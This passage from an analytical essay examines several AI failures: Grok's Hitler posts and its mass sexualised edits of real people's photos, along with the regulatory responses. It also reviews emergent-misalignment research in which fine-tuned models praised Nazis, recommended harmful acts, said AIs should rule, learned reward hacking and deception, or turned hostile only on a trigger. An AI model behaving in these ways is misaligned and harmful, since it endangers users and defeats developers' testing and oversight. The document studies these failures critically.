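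Repetition is much weaker evidence of intent, because a company could fail repeatedly through either deliberate steering or carelessness. The direction of the failures is slightly better evidence. The February line protected Musk, the May line promoted a claim he often makes, and the July lines served his wish for a less politically correct bot. Random mistakes would not all favor his interests or views. But over the July 4 weekend Grok also blamed cuts by Musk and Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, so the steering was far from complete. And nobody at xAI had an obvious reason to want praise of Hitler, which embarrassed the company and led it to switch the bot off.

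The most likely explanation is that xAI was deliberately moving Grok to the right through quick, weakly checked edits to its instructions, so its accidental behavior tended to lean right too. The posts about Hitler were an unintended effect of a change, but xAI's policy made such an effect more likely.

xAI can fairly say that July was different from May. In May someone had edited the prompt, whereas in July a code update brought back old text, so a rule about reviewing prompt edits might not have caught it. But the purpose of the May promises was to make sure that nobody changed Grok's instructions without review, and a change in code can do that as easily as an edit. Comparing the final text that reaches the model with the approved version is a simple automatic check, and it would have caught the extra lines before any user saw them. xAI described thorough testing before releases, but it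 didn't say whether anyone had run those tests on the Monday night update. Either staff skipped the tests or the tests missed the problem.

The round-the-clock monitoring that xAI had promised two months earlier doesn't seem to have worked well either. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but it didn't disable the bot until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. The company could have acted much faster to switch off a bot that was praising Hitler.

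By July, xAI could not plausibly claim to be surprised by this kind of failure. It had known since February that one person could change the instructions without anyone checking, and since May that a bad instruction could spread extremist claims across X within hours. It could still have been surprised by "MechaHitler", but as with the rat in the gasoline case, the odd form of the accident does not excuse the company.

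xAI's explanation was more specific than Microsoft's had been, since it quoted the lines it blamed and apologised within four days. It launched Grok 4 before it had given that explanation, one day after shutting down the bot. Fortune (2025) reported that the new model came without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, and that xAI claimed to have evaluated it internally but gave no details. Grok's next scandal, over sexualised images of real people, began that December.

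## Grok's sexualised images of real people, December 2025 to January 2026

Presumably, hardly anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. Five months later, the chatbot caused a bigger scandal by producing sexualised images of real people at users' request.

Grok had been able to generate images on X since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In December 2025, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account, as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation of February 2026. Users could now reply to a stranger's photo, tag @grok and ask for a change, and the bot would publicly post the altered photo. Many users asked it to undress women and children or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

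Interest surged on December 31, when Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days after. Musk's post spread a trend that had already begun. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes requests to undress people escalating throughout December.

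X limited the bot's image tools to paying subscribers around January 9. On January 14 it announced that it had blocked the bot from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing.

### Counting the images

Two research groups and the *New York Times* estimated how much of Grok's output on X was sexualised. All three used AI models to sort the images, but they covered different dates and counted different things.

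| | Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | AI Forensics | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 20,000, with no filter for content | 525,000 |
| What counted | Sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, other sexual imagery | Minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualised images of women |
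| Share of images | 65% | 53% | At least 41% |
| Sexualised images of apparent children | 101 | 30 | No separate count |

CCDH, a British non-profit, used a sample to estimate how many of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in those 11 days were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, which scales up to 3,002,712, and 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

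Chance adds little uncertainty to the first figure. For a share $p$ in a random sample of $n$ images, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This comes to about 0.7 percentage points for the 65%, or about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and the same formula gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The formula also doesn't account for errors in judging age from a picture.

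The 3 million figure depends heavily on CCDH's definition of a sexualised image, which included ordinary swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also notes that CCDH didn't look at the prompts. Its estimate therefore combines photos of real people altered without their consent, pictures Grok generated from text descriptions alone, and pictures people requested of themselves, as Musk did. Because it is an estimate of images, it doesn't show how many victims there were.

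In *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report, 95% of 50,000 posts mentioning @grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures suggest that people mostly used Grok on other people's posts. However, they cover every kind of request, of which about a quarter or more were for images, and they don't measure the share of images made without consent.

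Bouchaud found that 2% of Grok's images, about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though many of these were presumably innocent. Checking them by hand, he identified 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The gap may be partly due to the dates, since most of his sample predates Musk's post, and partly to CCDH's wider definition. Even at his lower rate, there would be about 7,000 such images among all 4.6 million. Some of the people in the images appeared to be under five.

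Later writers have sometimes presented these estimates as firmer than they are. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure is the middle of a range, and a court might not find that every image it counted meets the legal definition.

### What the company said

The best-known explanation came from the Grok account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them," according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The same account had posted an apology on December 28 for sexualised images of two young girls. The account posts text the chatbot generates in response to users, so a person may not have written either statement. Without confirmation from xAI, neither is good evidence of what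 the company knew or was doing.

X put the responsibility on users. TechSpot quotes a spokesperson: "Anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. xAI acted on this in July 2026 by suing a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). A user who requests such an image is a cause of it, but not necessarily the only one.

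Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes make it do something unexpected, and that xAI fixes such bugs immediately. But AI Forensics found that Grok complied with short, plain requests, so users didn't need tricks like the one Kevin Liu used on Sydney.

Musk also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That may be true, but the complaint was not limited to nude images. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Grok typically refused to generate nude images but agreed to put the people in photos into revealing clothes. So xAI had set the limit for the bot on X at nudity, and most of the abuse stopped just short of it.

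### What the *Washington Post* reported

Siddiqui and colleagues described a company that had relaxed its rules on sexual content and ignored its staff. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, and many of their main claims rest on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities | Two unnamed people |
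| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok | Two unnamed people |
| xAI first told staff to skip sexual material when labelling Grok's output, then relaxed the rule by summer 2025 | Three unnamed people for the old rule, two for the change |
| From spring 2025, Grok obeyed about 90% of requests to "undress" someone | One unnamed person's estimate |
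| xAI asked staff to sign a waiver about working with sexual content | Two former employees and a copy of the waiver |
| xAI told its companion chatbots to keep users talking, and told one to be sexual | Website code that the *Post* obtained and verified |

Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions about these claims. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, which is consistent with a small team but doesn't confirm its size. Vergnolle attributes the staffing figure to internal documents, but the *Post* attributes it to two people.

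Former employees may have grievances, and the same two people could be behind several of the claims, but some of what they said fits the public record. In June 2025, a post on X pointing out that Grok was responding to requests to undress women got more than 27 million views. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, the month of the merger.

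The staffing claim may matter less than the headlines suggested. The *Post* describes that team's job as preventing major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons. X had its own safety teams, and two of the sources said those teams struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. One person with authority over both companies' image tools might have helped more than three additional cyberweapons specialists.

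The warnings matter more because they were specific enough to test. Anyone could upload a photo of a real person and see whether Grok would make a sexual image of them. The June post was also public, so there is evidence of a prior warning even if every unnamed source is wrong.

The reporting on user time suggests a motive. A company that measures seconds of conversation has a reason to tolerate whatever holds attention, as OpenAI did when it counted returning users. The market research firm Sensor Tower found that daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. But the relaxed rules also served products such as Ani, a fictional companion. Permitting sexual talk with an invented character is a different decision from permitting edits to a stranger's photo, and the *Post* found no instruction to allow the edits.

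### A missing limit

Grok's behaviour needs little explanation here because users asked for the images. The question is why nothing stopped it from making them, whereas in July the puzzle was why it had written things that so few people wanted.

The causal test is awkward when the cause is an absence. If a swimmer drowns at a public pool with no lifeguard, a lifeguard would have saved them, but so would a strong swimmer who stayed at home that day. People blame the lack of a lifeguard because pools are expected to have one and the operator could have hired one. Likewise, whether the missing limit on Grok was a failure by xAI depends on what people could expect of the company and what it was able to do.

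The *Post* reports that the largest AI companies typically place strict limits on editing images, to prevent child abuse material and fakes of celebrities. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* notes that ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts before generating an image and that Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. It found far less visible abuse of either tool. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the difference comes from people using those tools in private, while Grok posted its results publicly.

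X also showed that it could add a limit quickly. AI Forensics found that about half of Grok's images in late December showed people in minimal clothing, but less than 10% did by January 13–14. The comparison has no control group, and the restriction to subscribers took effect between the two measurements, when verified users' share of image generations rose from 22% to virtually 100%. Interest in the craze may also have faded. Even so, such a large fall within two weeks makes it hard to believe that the problem was technically difficult.

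The limit had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the separate Grok app and website had not changed. X's rules on generating new images, rather than editing existing ones, applied only where such images were illegal. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

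xAI has a reasonable defence of looser rules in general. Pictures of adults in swimwear are legal in most places, people edit their own photos for fun, and any filter strict enough to stop every abuse will annoy many innocent users. Tools for undressing people in photos also existed long before Grok. But xAI could have refused to change the clothes in photos that somebody else had posted without banning all bikini edits, and that rule would still have allowed Musk's picture.

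This failure belongs in the earlier category of behaviour that a company instructs or permits, though the evidence for that is stronger for January than for December. For December, the claim that xAI knew what users would do rests on the *Post*'s sources and the viral post from June. By January 9 the company undoubtedly knew, and that day it kept the feature for paying users. It therefore clearly permitted the behaviour for at least the next five days.

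### The investigations

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12, and California's attorney general opened an investigation two days later. The main European inquiries, which address quite different questions, had apparently reached no conclusion by early December 2026.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act on January 12. It must decide whether X met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content, which include assessing the risk beforehand, making reporting easy and handling reports properly. Ofcom doesn't have to show why Grok produced any particular image. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

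In October, Ofcom announced in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think X failed to comply, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom also found that accounts without age checks could still see some pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation.

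Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, nevertheless restricted the app after Ofcom approached the company. It blocked images of real people in revealing clothes in January and later stopped UK users from generating pornography.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before deploying any function with a "critical impact" on those risks. PPC Land lists the articles at stake as 34, 35 and 42. To win, the Commission has to show that X neglected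 a duty to anticipate risks, but not that anyone at X wanted the images.

Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the Act and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item" and its controls adequate. One of those controls was matching images against a database of known illegal ones, which would not automatically catch a new image made by Grok. AI Forensics noted that X did name generative AI in general as a significant source of risk, so the company had considered the category but left out its own product.

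X could argue that its reports need not cover Grok because Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle answers that Grok comes in three variants, each either part of X or a system related to it. Her full study was not yet published in December, and the Commission may disagree about which variants the reports must cover. But X's bot posted the images on X, so it's difficult to see why the reports wouldn't have to cover that variant.

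The French inquiry is criminal. According to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, Paris prosecutors added the images to an existing investigation of X on January 2, after two members of parliament contacted them about an offence that carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. Police searched X's Paris office in February. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that Musk missed a summons on April 20 and that investigating judges had taken over the case by May 7. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which is well short of a conviction. To convict, a court would have to find that a particular person or company committed an offence or took part in one, so a poor risk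 assessment alone would not be enough.

On November 23 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the entities that develop Grok, claiming they had presented Grok as safe when it lacked the promised protections. Libnanews' *la Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX pour des images générées sans consentement* reports that the company condemned sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent. The cases depend on what the companies told the public, so the states will have to compare Grok's actual safeguards with the advertised ones.

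The scandal also changed European law. In early December 2026 the EU began to enforce a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Under such a rule, a regulator can object to the tool itself without first showing that a platform's paperwork was inadequate. How much of Grok's output the ban would have covered depends on the meaning of "sexually explicit". AI Forensics had warned in January 2026 that laws built around that phrase tend not to cover pictures of women in bikinis, which users had been asking Grok for.

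## Experiments in which narrow training produced broad misbehaviour

Users asked Grok for sexualised images, as xAI had good reason to expect. Other behaviour is much harder to predict. In February 2025, researchers reported that a chatbot they had trained to write insecure code had begun praising Nazis and recommending violence in conversations unrelated to code. They couldn't fully explain why.

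The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. They could fine-tune several copies of the same model on slightly different examples and compare the results, which nobody outside Microsoft or xAI could do with Sydney or Grok.

### The insecure code experiment

The discovery was an accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Owain Evans and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The model then described its decision-making as "bold", although the examples never used words like "risk".

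The team repeated the exercise with 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the examples never pointed out. When the researchers asked the new model to rate the security of its code out of 100, its answer was 15. Its rating of its own alignment, meaning how well it fitted human values, was 40.

That low score made Jan Betley, Evans and their co-authors curious. The model refused to give them a napalm recipe. Then they tried harmless questions. The model told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills and suggested antifreeze muffins to a user who was fed up with her husband. It also said that AIs should rule the world. They called this emergent misalignment, which is also the name of their paper.

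GPT-4o gave answers like these about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. The lower figure is the better guide. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the experimenters picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but had registered the 48 in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model, showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, also showed it.

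The comparisons between versions are more informative than the rates. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes most of these comparisons.

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 requests answered with insecure code | Often hostile or dangerous |
| The same requests answered with secure code | Normal |
| Insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, such as a class | Normal in the original tests |
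| Only 500 different examples of insecure code | Little misbehaviour |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request | Hostile only when the trigger was present |
| Numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 1488 | Hostile |

The educational version is the most important because its answers contained exactly the same insecure code as the first version's, and only the users' requests were different. So learning to write bad code can't be enough to cause the hostility. In the harmful examples, the assistant slipped flaws into the work of someone who hadn't asked for them, which is a kind of betrayal, while in the educational examples it did what a student asked. Evans concluded that "intention matters, not just the code".

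### Did anyone expect it?

Before publishing, the team described various experimental results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. According to The Decoder, the researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the remarks about Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is good evidence that specialists did not expect the results, and asking before publication avoided some hindsight bias. Incorrect predictions recorded before the experiment would have been stronger evidence.

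The obvious safety test in 2024 would have made the insecure-code model look fairly safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers had already shown that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A careful developer would therefore have checked whether a fine-tuned model still refused them. The insecure-code model refused the napalm request, and it refused malicious requests much more often than a "jailbroken" model that the researchers had deliberately trained to comply.

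### OpenAI's persona features

Four months later, a team at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either right or wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misbehaviour, and none of the sets of right answers did. After learning bad advice about cars, one copy answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch by reading through the data, produced slightly more misbehaviour than cartoonish ones.

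The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave high scores to incorrect answers. This was surprising because a score carries very little information, whereas thousands of written examples might pass on an author's malice in small details of style. Wang and colleagues inferred that general misbehaviour must be easy for a model to reach, perhaps because something like it already exists inside the model.

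Researchers at OpenAI looked for the source of the misbehaviour inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the model's features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on a set of 44 test questions, then artificially turned up each one. Ten of them strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona", normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

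One suggested explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to write as many kinds of character, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen the characters who give such answers, because that is an easy way to fit the examples. Those characters have other bad habits, so the model would become unpleasant on other subjects too.

Wang and colleagues found a possible early warning of misbehaviour and a repair that needs little training. When they mixed wrong health advice into a correct dataset, they detected misbehaviour with their 44 questions once a quarter of the data was wrong. With insecure code, it took three quarters. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Training a misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, lowered its score to 0.1%, which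 was a single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%.

The researchers were cautious about what this proves because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and were comparing models separated by a short period of training. A company looking for an unknown fault after months of post-training would have a much harder job.

The paper also reports unexpected behaviour in a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI keeps for internal testing and trains to answer every request, including harmful ones. This model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised the subject. Nobody at OpenAI had known about this, and the paper gives unintended generalisation from the training as the likely explanation. Because the behaviour came from a developer's own training, it is more direct evidence that a company can be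 surprised by its model than the insecure-code experiment, in which outsiders deliberately used bad examples.

### Learning to cheat

Most of these experiments are artificial in that someone wrote bad examples on purpose. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute made this objection in the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, a collection of expert reactions. He said that harmless fine-tuning practically never produced broad misbehaviour in the original study, so the effect "will rarely occur by accident".

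Anthropic's study, published in late 2025, is the best reply to him. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing what its developers wanted, for example by getting a program to pass its tests without working properly. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit the scoring, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also became deceptive in other ways. Loopholes in scoring are common in AI training, so a developer could cause this without including any malicious examples.

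The instructions given during training mattered, as they had in the insecure code experiment. Strictly forbidding the cheating made the broader misbehaviour more likely. Telling the model that cheating was allowed in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misbehaviour. As with the educational requests, a model that cheats when cheating is permitted isn't learning to behave like a dishonest assistant. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used this technique in training its production models.

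Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored zero for misalignment on their 44 questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to make things up, and the toxic persona feature became more active. Both companies found that models that learned to cheat also became more dishonest, but only Anthropic found the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers had given their model hints about cheating beforehand, so their experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but is less useful for judging how often this happens without hints.

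The data doesn't have to be dishonest either. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences, with one set of examples expressing unpopular aesthetic tastes and another scatological ones. On Betley's eight questions, 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, met the usual definition of emergent misalignment, about the same as an earlier result for insecure code. This weakens Röttger's objection, although training a chatbot on such preferences is still unusual.

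### How robust is the effect?

*Nature* published an extended version of the original work in January 2026. By then other groups had found higher rates of misbehaviour. Researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers about 40% of the time after training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for models trained on the same three kinds of advice and tested on 168 questions outside the training subject.

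The largest replication casts more doubt on the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o and of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code. Because any fine-tuning can do some harm, they counted the effect only where the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. The models had to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a confrontation with a gun after training on insecure code. The effect was clear in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in each of two runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

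They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code first and turned hostile later. In five of seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They therefore call emergent misalignment "an avoidable training artifact". But they found the safe stopping point by testing each saved version of the model for misalignment, and a developer who doesn't run such a test won't know when to stop.

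The quick repair is less certain than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to stop the misbehaviour, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misbehave again. They tested one model with 14 billion parameters, so their finding doesn't overturn OpenAI's result with GPT-4o, but OpenAI's repair needs the same check.

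Researchers also disagree about the persona explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support it in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, where they found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect depends on the training data rather than on a switch to an evil character. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misbehaviour fell by about half on average. They also identified the internal pattern linked to misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code, and found that removing this pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse.

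The two views are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest, since Wang and colleagues had also found that insecure code activated a different mix of features from bad advice. Li and colleagues' more practical result was a way to predict which questions would bring out the misbehaviour. Before any harmful training, they measured how close 822 questions from real users were to the training examples in the model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model later answered it, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores afterwards.

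Li and colleagues' method doesn't quite make the failure predictable. They averaged their scores over groups of up to 20 questions, and they began with datasets already known to cause trouble. A developer can use the method to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the training data is harmful. Like most of these studies, theirs also relied on an AI model to judge how evil each answer was, and the model's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.6).

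### When the standard test comes back clean

A model that shows no hostility when asked Betley's questions may still misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original experiment, studied what happens when only part of the training data is harmful, as it would be in a real accident.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no bad answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

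When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and harmless chat the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The figure rose to 22.3% when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python, which resembled the training examples. They then tried to correct models trained only on insecure code through further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models passed the standard test but still misbehaved when the question related to code.

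The educational version had the same weakness. In GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, it produced significant misbehaviour when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose, which the original experiments had not detected. Inoculation prompting also left some conditional misalignment, though less in conditions closer to how developers train their models. Both techniques are still useful because they often made bad answers rarer even when the cues were present.

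### Does this explain Grok's July posts?

Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, five months after a model trained on bad code had done the same in a laboratory. Simon McCallum, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, connected the two cases in the Science Media Centre's collection. He said Musk had tried to retrain Grok to give "non woke" answers, and this had led it to call itself MechaHitler and misbehave on many subjects.

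The theory is attractive because it accounts for a result xAI had no reason to want. It also fits Musk's public request, a few weeks earlier, for politically incorrect material to use in training. But nobody outside xAI has shown that the company used this material before July 8, and xAI doesn't mention training in the explanation Willison (2025) quotes.

Even if xAI did use the material, emergent misalignment would not necessarily be the explanation. The term describes bad behaviour that spreads beyond what the training examples contained. If the new data included antisemitic claims, Grok could have learned them directly. Emergent misalignment would be needed as an explanation only if the data contained no such claims.

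The posts also began suddenly and, according to xAI, only on X, which retraining doesn't easily explain. Conditional misalignment is one possible explanation, since training could have left Grok with a fault that appeared only when the prompt or the surrounding thread resembled certain training examples. But this would also account for almost any pattern of evidence, so it shouldn't count for much unless someone tests the June and July models side by side. Without such a test, the experiments show only that retraining can produce such posts.

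### What publication changes

A developer that caused emergent misalignment in 2024 would have had a good excuse, because the failure was foreseeable only in the general sense that models sometimes behave erratically. The specialists in Betley's survey found the result highly surprising, and the usual test for damage from fine-tuning measured something else.

Developers have had a much weaker excuse for missing this kind of failure since February 2025, when Betley and colleagues described it specifically enough to test for and made their questions available to anyone. If a model misbehaves in 5.9% of its answers, the rate they found on their larger set of questions, the chance that every answer looks fine is about 5% for 50 answers and 0.2% for 100. A company could ask that many questions in minutes, though someone would have to check the answers. A developer that fine-tunes a large model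 on a narrow task and never asks it about anything else has skipped a reasonable precaution.

In February 2025, the evidence that narrow training can produce broad misbehaviour was one preprint. By June, OpenAI had reproduced the effect in its own model and could no longer dismiss it as an oddity reported by others, and by January 2026 the finding had appeared in *Nature*. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model may know none of this, but the company that sells the fine-tuning service should, and it can warn customers or test the fine-tuned models. Filtering out malicious data may not be enough because, as Wang and colleagues point out, harmful examples can look innocent.

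A serious objection is that researchers publish more strange results about language models than any company can test for, and nobody manages to reproduce many of them. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that a model's creators see only a fraction of its possible uses, so they can't anticipate everything that might derail it. If developers had a duty to test for every published result, they could be blamed for missing any paper that later proved relevant.

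I think this objection is right about causes but much weaker when applied to results. Bad code, wrong medical advice and numbers with sinister associations are different causes, and the next paper will probably add another. But they all produce a model that gives malicious answers to innocent questions, and a developer can test for that after any training run without knowing which cause to suspect. One broad test therefore covers most of this literature. A finding that a model may recommend murder deserves a test sooner than one about its taste in music, and sooner still if other groups have reproduced it on models of a similar size.

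Dubiński and colleagues' results mean the precaution takes more work, because the broad test misses faults that appear only in response to a cue. But the cues come from the training data, which the developer has and outsiders usually don't. A company that trains a model on code can repeat its ordinary questions in a coding format, and Li and colleagues' method may help it choose the questions. It will still miss some cues, but a company that made a fair attempt to find them has a much better defence than one that asked only eight standard questions.

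Tying blame to published knowledge will also lead companies to disclose less if disclosure only ever counts against them. OpenAI, for example, voluntarily disclosed the fault in its helpful-only model, which made it harder for the company to claim surprise if something similar appears in a product. But publication also informs competitors, so they can't plead ignorance of the fault either.

A test for malice will still miss a model that picks up a strange but harmless habit, as OpenAI's models did with goblins.

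## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, 2025–2026

In April 2026, programmers using GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, noticed it kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes one who wondered why their AI agent "suddenly became a goblin". That month, readers of the published files for Codex found a line in its system prompt telling the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The line appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Willison (2026) quoted it on April 28, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

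The goblin habit harmed nobody, but it is a useful case because OpenAI traced it to a particular reward signal and published figures for most of the steps.

### The first count

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

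These percentages don't show how often users saw the word "goblin". If it had appeared in one answer in 10,000, a 175% rise would make it 2.75 in 10,000, and most users would never notice. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici criticises OpenAI for leaving out the absolute rates and the margins of error. The company says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time, and its account mentions no search for the cause until the next spring.

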